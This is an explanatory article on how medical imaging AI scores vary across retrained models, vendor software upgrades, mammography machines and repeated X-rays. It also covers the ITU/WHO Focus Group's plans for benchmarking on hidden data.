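There are nine ways to pair an ill patient with a healthy one. The first model scores the ill patient higher in every pair except C and D, and the second does so in every pair except A and E. Both models therefore have an AUROC of 8/9, or 0.89. At a threshold of 0.5, both detect two of the three ill patients and raise no false alarms, but the first model misses C and the second misses A.

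The Brier score and the expected calibration error are also equal, because both models give the ill patients scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 and the healthy patients scores of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Only a patient-by-patient comparison shows that patient A's score fell from 0.9 to 0.3.

A larger test set makes the AUROC more stable, but each patient's scores vary as much as before. Zech and colleagues compare the AUROC to an estimate of how often a weighted coin lands on heads, which gets more precise with more tosses. The range of the AUROC for pneumonia was 0.023 on the full test set of more than 20,000 X-rays and 0.054 on a sample of 792.

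Researchers who retrain their models often check only the AUROC. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) reports fine-tuning four chest X-ray models again with three new random seeds, the numbers that control chance events in training. The standard deviation of the AUROC was 0.001 or less for two of the models and 0.014 for the least stable. The paper describes the two most stable models as "essentially seed-invariant", which is true of their AUROC but may not be of the scores they give individual patients.

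### One draw from many

The variation among the 50 copies comes from training, not from the input, so these figures don't predict how much a patient's score would change if a radiographer took a second X-ray.

Unstable patient scores matter to a benchmark because the tested model is one of many possible copies that would have had a similar AUROC. The benchmark result describes the whole group fairly well. In the smaller sample, the usual 95% confidence intervals for a single copy's AUROC contained the average AUROC of all 50 copies in 698 of 700 cases. But which patients the system misses depends partly on which copy is used, so a developer who retrains it cannot assume that it will still correctly diagnose the patients it did before.

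Radiologists are also inconsistent. Zech and colleagues cite a study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which radiologists disagreed with a colleague's reading of an abdominal CT scan 30% of the time, and with their own earlier reading 25% of the time. A network could be more consistent, but its consistency has to be measured.

### How often retrained models disagree

In a larger experiment, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) measured how often the predicted class flips between retrained models. For *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, they trained 1,500 networks on five kinds of medical image. For each combination of dataset and architecture, they trained 50 copies that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer.

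Two randomly chosen copies of ResNet50 classified 3.3% of chest X-rays differently. On breast ultrasound, where only 546 training images were available, the rate was 10.0%. As with rotated skin images, the rate is much higher if a single differing result is enough for an image to count. Two copies of EfficientNetB2, another convolutional network, differed on 10.6% of the ultrasound images, but at least one of the 50 copies differed from the rest on 50% of the images.

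Choosing the best copy on validation data did not solve the problem, because copies that did well there often did worse on the test images. Lockfisch and colleagues conclude that nearly all the copies were statistically indistinguishable. Their main method was cautious, since it only checked whether the confidence intervals for two accuracies overlapped. With 500 test X-rays, it could not distinguish an error rate of 16.8% from one of 19%. A stricter test comparing answers image by image found more differences, especially on retinal scans. On the X-rays, though, it still could not distinguish 80 to 100% of the copies, depending on the architecture, from the first one trained.

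Larger networks were more stable only where they were also more accurate. Replacing a small EfficientNet with one almost four times its size raised accuracy on breast ultrasound from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 copies of the network agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points. On X-rays neither figure changed much, but 5.2% of the images went from agreement among all copies to disagreement, or the reverse.

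The low rate of disagreement on X-rays offers limited reassurance, because even the best ResNet50 was wrong 16.8% of the time, five times the rate of disagreement. Theory predicts that two members of a well-calibrated group of networks will disagree about as often as each of them is wrong. Since these networks disagreed much less often than that, most of the errors must be common to nearly all the copies, like those of Model B in the first section. Lockfisch and colleagues attribute this to biases that the copies share. The copies had also started from almost the same weights and seen the same training labels, some of which the researchers had assigned by a fixed rule because the original label was "uncertain". More varied training might have produced more disagreement.

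Studies of risk models based on patient records help show which patients are affected. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) reports that changed decisions cluster near the decision threshold, that neural networks vary more than simpler statistical models, and that more training data reduces the variation. Changed decisions can be expected to cluster near the threshold in image models too.

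### Averaging several models and what it costs

Zech and colleagues divided their 50 copies into five groups of ten and averaged the scores within each group. The mean coefficient of variation fell by almost 70%, from 0.543 for single copies to 0.169 for the averages.

This is the expected result if the copies deviate independently, because averaging n of them divides the standard deviation by √n, and 0.543/√10 is 0.172. Each additional copy helps less than the one before. Four copies halve the standard deviation, ten remove about two thirds of it, and removing 90% would take 100. More copies also mean more training for the developer and more computation for the clinic.

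The usual summary measures give developers little reason to average the scores of several copies of a network. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark of pneumonia in children, averaging three copies raised average precision, a measure of ranking, from 0.960 to 0.963 for ResNet50 and lowered it from 0.966 to 0.965 for VGG16. The largest gain was 0.014, for the small network ResNet18. If the copies varied independently, averaging three would also have cut the standard deviation of each child's score by about 42%, a reduction that average precision would barely reflect.

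Lockfisch and colleagues instead grouped two, five or ten copies of a network, accepted an answer only if every copy in the group agreed, and left the other cases to a doctor. When one group of ten ResNet50 copies had answered an X-ray, a second group gave the same answer 97.8% of the time, compared with 96.7% for two single copies. These figures understate the improvement, because the remaining 2.2% are almost certainly cases in which the second group gave no answer. Even for a patient on whom the copies are evenly split, the chance that all ten copies in one group answer yes and all ten in the other answer no is about two in a million.

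Under this rule, larger groups give a diagnosis in fewer cases, and doctors have to read the rest. On breast ultrasound, groups of ten ResNet50 copies matched each other less often than single copies did (87.9% compared with 90.0%), presumably because they abstained so often. Requiring unanimity also doesn't catch errors that all the copies share. A wrong diagnosis from ten networks may be more dangerous than one from a single network, since a doctor has more reason to believe it.

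A single model would take less compute to run than an ensemble. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) describes a training method that penalizes a network when its predictions differ from those of models trained on resampled data. On the Framingham heart data, the mean difference between predictions fell from 0.088 to 0.019. Ensembles were even more stable but harder to interpret. The tests used patient records, not images. Monte Carlo dropout also needs only one trained network, but Lemay and colleagues did not test whether it makes retrained networks agree.

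### When the vendor updates the software

Companies retrain their products on new data and change the design at the same time, so an update can alter scores more than a change in batch order does. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of a product that the World Health Organization recommends for tuberculosis screening. Both versions read X-rays of 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, 280 of whom had tested positive for the disease.

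The AUROC rose slightly from the old version to the new one, from 0.76 to 0.78, but the median score rose from 0.35 to 0.61. If a screening programme had kept its old threshold of 0.217, specificity would have fallen from 45.8% to 23.1% and diagnostic sensitivity would have risen from 90.4% to 96.4%. The programme would have sent 36% more people for laboratory tests. With a new threshold of 0.480, the new version performed about as well as the old one, and each detected 253 of the 280 cases.

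The totals don't show whether these were the same 253 people. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared individual scores from two versions of Transpara, a mammography product. They looked at 200 interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening round has found nothing. The old version gave its highest risk score to 90 of the 200 mammograms and the new version to 89, but only 66 mammograms got the highest score from both. Another 24 lost it and 23 gained it, much as patients A and C change places in the invented example.

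*Beyond overall accuracy* proposes that screening programmes treat an update as a change to a clinical intervention. Before switching, they would test the new version alongside the old one and reset the threshold, and they would have a plan for reverting to the old one. Running both versions on the same patients would also show which patients change rank, if someone compares the results patient by patient.

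### When the X-ray changes

When a hospital keeps the model unchanged, the remaining variation in scores comes from the images. Kim and colleagues tested an earlier Lunit detector, related to the tuberculosis product, on 169 patients whose lung nodules surgeons later removed. Each patient had two chest X-rays taken a short time apart, with no visible change between them.

The median difference between a patient's two scores was 1 to 2 percentage points, but the 95% limits of agreement were about ±30 points. At a threshold of 46%, the detector flagged 15 of the 169 patients (8.9%) on one X-ray but not the other, although all of them had a nodule. Scores varied most for nodules that were hard to see or had only a small solid part.

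Kim and colleagues nevertheless called the detector generally robust, partly because the intraclass correlation was between 0.83 and 0.90. They had received grants from Lunit, but the company had no part in the study.

Lemay and colleagues also altered the X-rays digitally. Shifting, rotating or skewing an image had little effect, with intraclass correlations of 0.984 to 0.996. Blurring and sharpening lowered the correlations to 0.872 to 0.968, and they point out that such processing can occur in ordinary use. A benchmark that tested only shifts and rotations would have missed the larger effect of blurring and sharpening.

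Clinics without digital X-ray files can send phone photographs of the film instead, but photographing it changes both sharpness and contrast. *Comparing the Output of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in Detecting Radiological Signs* covers a tuberculosis detector that analyzed each X-ray both as a digital file and as a smartphone photograph. The two results differed in 9.5% of the pairs, but a statistical test found no significant difference between the formats because about as many X-rays changed from positive to negative as the other way round. Two radiologists read the same pairs. One was slightly more consistent than the software (kappa of 0.85 versus 0.81), and the other was much less consistent (0.53).

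Stronger changes can also lower the AUROC. In *Pulmonary abnormality screening on chest x-rays from different machine specifications*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained EfficientNet-B6 networks to separate normal from abnormal X-rays, using images from one machine in a Vietnamese hospital. The networks differed in preprocessing. Histogram equalization spreads the brightness values more evenly over the available range, a contrast-limited version does this separately in small regions, and unsharp masking emphasizes edges. The researchers' own method standardizes the brightness inside the lungs and trains the network on copies with altered contrast, sharpness and noise.

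They then altered 1,278 test X-rays from the same hospital to different degrees. The table gives the AUROC on the original images and on the most heavily altered ones in each test, averaged over ten trained copies.

| Preprocessing | Original | Contrast | Sharpening | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram equalization | 0.962 | 0.636 | 0.729 | 0.555 |
| Contrast-limited equalization | 0.965 | 0.662 | 0.870 | 0.630 |
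| Unsharp masking | 0.965 | 0.565 | 0.553 | 0.500 |
| The researchers' method | 0.970 | 0.821 | 0.960 | 0.801 |

The four methods performed almost equally on the original images, but under strong noise the network with unsharp masking did no better than chance. The comparison favours the researchers' method because it was trained on the same three kinds of change used in the test. The strongest settings are probably more extreme than the changes found in most clinics. The test measured only the AUROC, not changes in individual patients' scores.

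The differences were just as large with real equipment. On 356 X-rays from an Indonesian hospital with an older type of detector, the AUROC was 0.944 with the researchers' method, 0.917 with histogram equalization, 0.705 with the contrast-limited version and 0.544 with unsharp masking. The results from the Vietnamese hospital, all between 0.962 and 0.970, did not indicate that the methods would differ this much elsewhere.

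## Mammography AI after a change of equipment or software

A mammography machine's software turns the signal from its X-ray detector into the image a radiologist reads. An update to this software can change the scores of an unchanged AI system. In Grampian, in north-east Scotland, such an update roughly tripled the number of women an AI system would have recalled for more tests.

### Three years of screening in Grampian

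The Grampian service takes two X-ray views of each breast. Two readers interpret the images, and if they disagree, a third decides. Researchers from the region's health service and the University of Aberdeen, working with the AI's vendor, collected 55,916 examinations from one complete screening cycle, April 2016 to March 2019. The service's five machines were all Hologic Selenia Dimensions models, and the researchers knew of no differences between them.

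The AI was Mia, a commercial system from Kheiron Medical Technologies that combines several deep-learning networks. It gave each examination a score between 0 and 1, long after the women had received their results. Kheiron had set the decision threshold in advance at 0.1117.

Mia separated women with cancer from the others well, with an AUROC of 0.95. But at the preset threshold, it would have recalled 47.7% of all women, compared with the 5.0% the service had recalled. Kheiron had trained and tested Mia on machines from four manufacturers, including an older Hologic model, but nobody had evaluated it on the Selenia Dimensions.

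The researchers then gave Kheiron a sample of 16,204 examinations to find a threshold for Grampian. The new threshold of 0.2938 lowered the recall rate, but the monthly rate jumped suddenly on four of the machines, at a different time for each. The image files showed that the jumps coincided with an upgrade of the machines' software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia's monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% with the old version and between 23.8% and 38.6% with the new one.

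The staggered dates make other explanations unlikely, since a change in the women attending would probably have affected all the machines at about the same time. The first human reader's monthly recall rate showed no such jump, ranging from 3.8% to 6.9% before the upgrade and from 2.5% to 7.9% after it. Because the service did not X-ray the same women with both versions, the data show that the scores shifted overall but not how much any one woman's score changed.

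Kheiron finally set one threshold for each software version, 0.2712 for the old and 0.4319 for the new. The researchers tested these thresholds on 45,444 examinations that had not been used to choose them.

| Measure | Mia, preset threshold | Mia, threshold for each version | First human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 48.3% | 13.0% | 5.4% |
| Specificity | 52.1% | 87.6% | 95.2% |
| Screen-detected cancers recalled, out of 303 | 298 | 277 | 261 |

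With the new thresholds, Mia missed 21 more cancers than with the preset one but recalled 16,033 fewer women, or about 760 fewer for each additional cancer missed. The recall rate of 13.0% is still above the 9% that the British screening programme accepts for double reading. Mia also flagged 16 more cancers than the first reader but recalled 3,450 more women, so these figures alone do not show which was the better reader.

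With the new thresholds, Mia would have recalled 47 (34.1%) of the 138 women with interval cancers. Recalling 13.0% of women at random would have included about 18 of them. The 47 included all three women whose earlier mammograms clearly showed a lesion, but also 15 of the 56 in whose mammograms specialists could see nothing even in hindsight. Recalling those 15 might not have led to an earlier diagnosis, because doctors would have had no visible lesion to investigate.

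### The arithmetic of a moved threshold

Suppose the logits of healthy women are normally distributed and the threshold recalls 4.0% of them, which places it 1.75 standard deviations above their average. If a software upgrade raises every logit by 0.57 standard deviations, the same threshold is only 1.18 standard deviations above the new average, and the recall rate among healthy women rises to 11.9%.

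The relative increase is larger when the threshold is stricter. The same shift raises a recall rate of 10% to 23.8%, and a rate of 1% to 4.0%. Screening programmes recall few women, so even a modest shift can multiply the number they recall.

The shift in Grampian's scores was probably modest too. In logits, Kheiron's two thresholds are −0.99 and −0.27, about 0.7 apart, while the two photographs of one cervix that scored 0.01 and 0.98 were 8.5 apart. But the Grampian upgrade seems to have raised most scores, whereas the cervical network's scores rose for some women and fell for others. Class flips in the same direction do not cancel out, so they change the recall rate.

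Adding the same amount to every woman's logit does not change the AUROC, because the women stay in the same order. Suppose the logits of women with cancer and of healthy women are normally distributed with the same spread, and the AUROC is 0.95. The average for cancers is then 2.33 standard deviations above the average for healthy women, and the threshold that recalls 4.0% of healthy women detects 72% of cancers. If an upgrade raises every logit by 0.57 standard deviations, the same threshold detects 87% of cancers but also recalls more healthy women. Someone who looked only at diagnostic sensitivity might think the AI had improved. Raising the threshold by 0.57 standard deviations restores both original rates. Temperature scaling could not do this, because it adds no constant to the logits.

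Pooling images from both versions can still lower the AUROC, because some pairs then compare women imaged under different versions. A woman with cancer scores higher than a healthy woman in 98% of pairs when the woman with cancer was imaged after the upgrade and the healthy woman before it, but in 89% when the order is reversed. If each version supplies half the women with cancer and half the healthy women, the pooled AUROC is the average of the two within-version values (0.95 and 0.95) and the two cross-version values (0.98 and 0.89), or about 0.943.

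So an upgrade that triples the recalls of healthy women lowers the pooled AUROC by less than 0.01. Pooling can also raise the AUROC. If a benchmark took all its cancers from after the upgrade and all its healthy women from before it, the AUROC would be 0.98, although the AI was no better at finding cancer.

### A live test in London

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google system first on old mammograms and then on new ones as they arrived. The old mammograms came from 115,973 women at five British screening services, mostly from 2015 and 2016. The researchers counted every cancer found within 39 months, including those that appeared after the screening round. By this strict standard, the AI had a sensitivity of 54.1% and a specificity of 94.3%, compared with 43.7% and 95.2% for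 the first human reader.

The AI recalled 6.3% of the 77,840 women imaged with an older Hologic model, the Lorad Selenia, and 10.9% of the 4,692 imaged with the newer Selenia Dimensions. The two groups contained different women, which may explain part of the gap, but Mia, another company's system, had also had trouble with the Selenia Dimensions, recalling nearly half of all women imaged with it.

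For the live test, Kelly and colleagues connected the AI to two screening services with 12 sites across London. It scored 9,266 examinations between November 2023 and February 2024 without affecting anyone's care. The researchers had chosen the initial thresholds using the historical images. After about two weeks, the AI was flagging far more women for recall than the first readers were, so they raised the thresholds.

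| Recall rate | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, initial threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First human reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI, new threshold | 6.7% | 10% |
| First human reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The target was an AI recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. Service 1 just met it, but service 2's rate was still more than five points above the first reader's. The AUROC, calculated for each breast, was 0.98 both on the old images and in the live test, so it did not reveal that the thresholds were wrong.

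Kelly and colleagues suggest other causes besides the new machines. The human readers had become more specific since 2016, especially at service 2, which widened the gap between them and the AI. The mix of women also varied from week to week, and cancer was more common after the threshold change. The live test included only 73 cancers, too few to measure precisely how the new thresholds affected sensitivity.

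### Three machines in one Swiss programme

A screening programme that uses several kinds of machine can face the same problem without an upgrade. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, studied 22,673 mammograms taken in 2022 and 2023 at six screening sites in the canton of St. Gallen, on machines from Siemens, Philips and GE. The programme had detected 115 cancers, and doctors diagnosed another 15 within a year of a screening that had seemed clear.

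The researchers ran ProFound AI, a commercial system from iCAD licensed for all three machines, on the stored images. The system scores each examination from 0 to 100. The researchers then looked for the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, first for all the machines together and then for each one separately.

| Measure | Siemens | Philips | GE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 11,773 | 5,764 | 5,136 |
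| Median score, all women | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Median score, screen-detected cancers | 75 | 28 | 74 |
| Women flagged at the common threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% |
| Sensitivity at the common threshold | 90.5% | 65.7% | 90.5% |
| Machine's own threshold | 37 | 16 | 30 |
| Women flagged at that threshold | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% |
| Sensitivity at that threshold | 87.8% | 77.1% | 90.5% |

Differences between the women do not seem to explain the low Philips scores. After adjusting for age, breast density, family history, earlier breast surgery and whether it was a woman's first screening, Blum and colleagues still found average scores of about 17 for Siemens, 16 for GE and 6 for Philips.

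At the common threshold, the AI missed 16 of the 115 cancers the programme had found, and 12 of the 16 were on Philips images. Separate thresholds reduced the share of women flagged from 18.6% to 12.7% and raised the number of these cancers detected from 99 to 101. But the AI still missed eight of the 33 screen-detected cancers on the Philips machine. Blum and colleagues suggest that it may be safer not to use an AI on a machine where it performs badly. They suspect the AI was trained on too few Philips images. An iCAD executive told them that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

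If so, the Philips problem differs from the one in Grampian. A new threshold can correct a shift that affects all scores equally, but it cannot fix a network that is worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue on one machine's images.

The evidence for this is limited, however. With a separate threshold for each manufacturer, the average of sensitivity and specificity was 84.6% for Philips, 86.8% for GE and 87.7% for Siemens, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. The Philips threshold flagged only half as many women as the GE threshold. A lower one would have flagged more women and might have caught some of the eight missed cancers.

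The researchers' method of choosing thresholds also weights a percentage point of specificity and a percentage point of sensitivity equally. In this programme, a point of specificity corresponded to about 225 healthy women and a point of sensitivity to 1.3 cancers. A screening programme might want a different balance. The data included too few cancers to set the thresholds on one part and test them on another, so the results with separate thresholds are probably somewhat optimistic.

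### Do radiologists vary too?

A new mammography machine could affect radiologists as well as AI. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) compares AI and radiologists on 28,278 screening mammograms from 22,626 women. Of these mammograms, 324 led to a cancer diagnosis within a year. The AI combined models from the DREAM Challenge, a public competition. The study relates the accuracy of the AI and of the radiologists to seven features of each examination, including the machine version, X-ray exposure and breast compression force.

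The performance of both the AI and the radiologists varied with features such as exposure and compression force, by up to 10 percentage points in sensitivity and 5 points in specificity, but the two were not always affected by the same features. When exposure rose by one standard deviation, the AI's specificity fell by 4.5 points, while the radiologists' did not change significantly. When compression force rose by one standard deviation, the radiologists' specificity fell by 1.3 points and the AI's did not change significantly.

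These losses are not directly comparable because the AI started from a lower specificity, 76.9% compared with 88.7% for the radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads*. If suspicion is normally distributed among healthy women, more of them lie close to the AI's threshold than to the radiologists', so the same shift in suspicion lowers the AI's specificity about 1.6 times as much. A shift that lowered the AI's specificity by 4.5 points would lower the radiologists' by about 2.8. The different starting points therefore explain some of the gap between the losses, but probably not all of it.

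In St. Gallen, the radiologists' decisions also varied between machines, but much less than the AI's did. They referred 5.4% of Siemens examinations, 6.1% of GE examinations and 8.2% of Philips examinations to a conference for discussion. The highest rate is 1.5 times the lowest, whereas the AI at its common threshold flagged 4.7 times as many women on Siemens as on Philips. The radiologists' referral rate was highest on Philips, where the AI flagged women least often.

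Human readers depend more than the AI on having earlier images for comparison. In the five British services, the first reader recalled 11.8% of women at their first screening and about 4.5% of those who had been screened before. Google's system, which does not use earlier images, recalled 7.1% and about 6.4%, respectively. At first screenings, it found slightly more cancers than the first reader while recalling fewer women.

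Radiologists also differ from one another. Yee's *What factors affect radiologists' mammography interpretations?* reports on a study that linked better screening results to a radiologist's location and to specialization in breast imaging. Having several readers limits the effect of these differences. Grampian had 11 readers, so a change in one reader's habits affected only some of the women, and a second reader checked the result. When a single AI system scores every examination, a shift in its scores affects all of them.

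### Repeated exposures of an artificial breast

Hospital physicists could check an AI after an upgrade by X-raying a phantom, an artificial breast that stays the same between tests. Alström, Bjerkén and colleagues tried this with a phantom containing a lesion that radiologists considered highly suspicious (*Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings*, 2026). They X-rayed it on one Siemens machine, and the lesion was rated from 1 to 100 by Transpara, the product with two versions that gave different results for interval cancers.

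Very low exposures produced noisy images and, as expected, low scores. More surprisingly, scores also varied between repeated images taken with identical settings. At the exposure the machine selected for clinical use, five images of the motionless phantom scored between 33 and 56, with a standard deviation of 9. At half that exposure, the scores ranged from 36 to 63.

The repeated images differed only in the random noise of the X-ray exposure, so the output shifted without any change in the patient, the machine or the software. This shift does not translate directly into changed diagnoses, because Transpara converts the highest score from all of a woman's images into an overall score from 1 to 10. The AI also detected the lesion every time at the clinical setting. But the lesion scores varied enough to span more than one of the product's risk categories.

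It also makes a phantom less useful for detecting the effect of an upgrade. With a standard deviation of 9 and five images before the upgrade and five after, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 5.7 points. A real change of less than about 11 points could easily be mistaken for chance variation. A physicist can take more images with little effort, but one phantom with one lesion cannot represent the variety of breasts in a screening population.

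### What local recalibration requires

Setting a new threshold requires no retraining, and the main burden is collecting the data. Kheiron's sample included 200 women with confirmed cancer and 4,000 whose next screening, three years later, confirmed they were healthy. The data from after the software upgrade included so few cancers that Kheiron needed 35 more to set a reliable threshold for the new version.

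The service had detected 450 cancers in three years, so finding another 200 would take about 16 months. Confirming that the other women were healthy would take three more years. By 2023 the Grampian machines were running version 1.10, so a threshold based on complete follow-up could be out of date before it was ready.

Adjusting the threshold until the recall rate looks right, as Kelly and colleagues did after two weeks, is much quicker. With a normal recall rate of 4.0%, chance alone would usually produce 28 to 52 recalls among 1,000 healthy women, so a jump to 119 would be obvious.

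A loss of sensitivity is far harder to notice. About eight in a thousand women have detectable cancer, so a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% would mean less than one additional missed cancer per thousand women. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers for each group of women. A programme that wanted separate figures for each machine and software version would need that many cancers for each.

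The recall rate can also be falsely reassuring. On the Philips machine in St. Gallen, the common threshold flagged 5.0% of women, but the AI missed 12 of 33 screen-detected cancers. A programme that checked only the recall rate would find that figure reasonable and would be alarmed instead by the other two machines, where the same threshold flagged more than 22% of women.

A programme may need several thresholds at the same time. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* finds that screening services were using several versions of Hologic's software at once, and that there was also variation in other settings likely to affect the images. It assigns responsibility jointly to AI suppliers, machine manufacturers, hospital physicists and screening units, so each would have to tell the others before changing anything. Radiologists who see the scores would also need to know which machine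 produced each image, because in St. Gallen a score of 20 was above the threshold for Philips machines and below it for Siemens machines.

Recalibration may not happen even when the problem is known. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes a later study of 10,889 women, in which Grampian used a newer version of Mia alongside its human readers. The service postponed all changes to its mammography machines until the study ended. Kheiron recommended recalibrating Mia beforehand, but the researchers had neither the time nor the necessary approvals, so they used thresholds based on the older Grampian images. At one of these thresholds, Mia flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier evaluation. De Vries and colleagues could not tell whether the difference was ordinary variation or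 the result of newer machine software.

The high rate did less harm because Mia did not make the decisions alone. Senior readers reviewed the cases of 1,345 women whom Mia had flagged but the ordinary readers had not recalled. They usually needed less than 30 seconds for each case and called back only 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. A service with enough readers can therefore tolerate a threshold that is somewhat too low, though the reviews take up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

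A programme that changes the threshold must also decide whether its system is still the one that researchers tested. The network is the same, so evidence about its AUROC still applies if the images are similar, but the sensitivity and specificity measured at the old threshold do not. Regulators have their own rules about which changes require a new approval. Regardless of these rules, the programme needs to test the new threshold on women whose images were not used to set it, which means collecting still more local cancer cases.

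## The ITU and WHO plan for testing on hidden data

Most of these results come from research teams that chose their own images and measures, so their systems are hard to compare. To change this, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunication standards, and the World Health Organization (WHO) started a Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health in July 2018. According to ITU's *Focus Group on "Artificial Intelligence for Health"*, the goal was a standard way to evaluate AI that supports diagnosis, triage or treatment decisions. ITU's terms of reference for the group included open benchmarks "targeted to become international standards".

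### How the test was meant to work

In slides from January 2019, Markus Wenzel of the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin described the group's plan to choose medical tasks, collect test data for each and agree on performance measures. The group would then invite developers to submit their systems, run these on the test data and compare the outputs with the known diagnoses. The first eight topics included skin lesions, diabetic eye disease, breast cancer in tissue samples and the identification of snakes from photographs. The number of topic groups later grew to 24, and each used the same template for its benchmarking plan (ITU, 2023).

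Developers were never to see the test data. Under ITU's *Draft criteria for data to be accepted by the Focus Group* (2018), anyone who contributed hidden data had to describe how they had kept it secret, name everyone with access to it, and take no part in the evaluation. They also had to supply a protocol detailed enough for another institution to collect more data in the same way.

ITU's *AI for Health Specification Evaluation Considerations* (2020), a working draft, explains how this would work. A developer packages a trained model with everything it needs to run and uploads it. A server without an internet connection gives the model the test images, compares its answers with the diagnoses and reports the results. Both the images and the diagnoses have to stay hidden, because a developer who had the images could pay experts to label them and then tune the model to those labels.

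The draft also considers two alternatives. In the first, the model stays on the developer's computer and receives the images over the internet. This protects trade secrets, but the developer can keep the images. The organisers therefore need new test data every time and have to test all competing models at once. In the second, the organisers send the model to several hospitals, which test it on data that never leave the hospital.

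### What hiding the data prevents

A model that has memorised the test images can get an excellent score and still fail on new patients. Hiding the images prevents memorisation, but developers can still tune a model to a hidden test by submitting it repeatedly and keeping the changes that raise its score.

Suppose a developer submits 100 versions of a network to a test with 1,000 cases, and each version would correctly classify 80% of all such patients. Each version's score will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. If the versions make independent errors, the highest of the 100 scores will be about 83%, although the version that achieves it is no better than the others. With five submissions, the highest score will be about 81.5%. Real versions of one network share many of their errors, so the gain would usually be smaller. The 2020 draft therefore lets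 the organisers limit the number of submissions.

The limit matters even more if developers submit only a list of answers. A developer could change one answer and submit the list again. In a test with 1,000 cases, the accuracy would rise or fall by 0.1 percentage points, and the developer would learn the correct diagnosis for that case.

### Downloadable images in the radiology plan

The radiology group nevertheless planned to use lists of answers. In ITU's *Topic Description Document for the Topic Group on AI for radiology (TG-Radiology)* (2023), developers download the test images and a table with one column for the image's identification number and another for the system's answer. They fill in the second column and send the table back. Only the diagnoses stay hidden. The group chose this method so that developers would not have to hand over their systems, but it allows the hand-labelling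 that the 2020 draft was meant to prevent.

The platform was to start with 12 chest diseases labelled in three public X-ray collections. If the test images came from the same collections, developers might already have trained their systems on those images.

The group tried out its auditing platform with undisclosed data. An imaging company in India provided 917 cases for diagnosing COVID-19 from chest X-rays, 436 with a positive PCR test and 481 without the disease.

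A second trial compared two systems from minoHealth AI Labs, a company in Ghana, with four radiologists on 100 chest X-rays. In detecting an enlarged heart, the systems had AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.97, and the radiologists' ranged from 0.77 to 0.87. But the company had collected 59 of the 100 images, and one of its staff edited the radiology document. The 2018 draft criteria would have barred a company from the evaluation if it had supplied test data.

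### Little on calibration, nothing on repeated images

Unlike Model B, Model A from the first section gives answers that vary between images of the same patient. To detect this difference, organisers would need several images of each patient and a measure that compares the answers, whether or not the test data is hidden.

The 2020 draft left robustness to a separate document on test metrics. ITU's *Overview of the FG-AI4H deliverables* (2023) lists that document among those the group planned but did not approve for publication. The group also did not approve its planned documents on the evaluation process and the assessment platform.

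The group did approve ITU's *Clinical evaluation of AI for health* (2023). It recommends testing on data from hospitals that did not supply the training images, and reporting accuracy, predictive values and the AUROC, both overall and for groups such as men and women. It also includes a question for developers about what would happen if other computer systems changed the input data, as the mammography software upgrade in Grampian did. Neither the text nor its checklist recommends measuring calibration or comparing scores from repeated images of the same patient.

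The radiology document defines the Brier score and cross-entropy, but the group chose only the ROC curve, the AUROC and accuracy for its platform, none of which measures calibration.

A draft checklist for auditors comes closer to addressing the problem. It requires developers to state their decision thresholds and say whether they have estimated how performance varies with hardware and software outside the product's specification. However, the second requirement covers overall performance, not changes in individual diagnoses.

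The radiology group also defined a "patient level accuracy" for patients with several images. The tester calculates the share of each patient's images that the system classified correctly and averages these shares over all patients. With two images per patient, Models A and B would still look the same:

| Result for a patient's two images | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 64% of patients | 80% of patients |
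| One correct, one wrong | 32% | 0% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 20% |
| Patient-level accuracy | 80% | 80% |

A patient with one correct and one wrong answer counts as half correct, so the average doesn't show the disagreement. The organisers would already have the data to report this disagreement separately.

The closed platform in the 2020 draft would suit such a test better than the downloadable images. A developer who can see the images could find the ones that show the same patient and give them the same answer, or average their scores. On a closed platform, only the submitted program has access to the images. It could still store earlier images and look for matches, so the organisers would have to restart it for each image.

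### From the stored file to the score

A score also depends on how software prepares the image. Hospitals store X-rays in a format called DICOM, usually with far more brightness levels than the 256 in an ordinary JPEG or PNG file. The radiology document describes three ways to convert them: inside the AI product, with a separate program, or with an online tool. The last two leave more room for user error.

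The ITU suggests that losing brightness levels may be negligible, because people cannot see the difference and doctors usually label images on ordinary monitors. This argument is weak when applied to a CNN, because people cannot see a one-pixel shift either, and such shifts change some networks' predictions.

During conversion, the software also sets a contrast window, the range of stored values that it spreads between black and white. Values below the range become black, and those above it become white. The table shows how two windows convert the same three values from an image with 4,096 levels.

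| Stored value | Window from 0 to 4,095 | Window from 800 to 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 75 | 85 |
| 2,500 | 156 | 255 |
| 3,000 | 187 | 255 |

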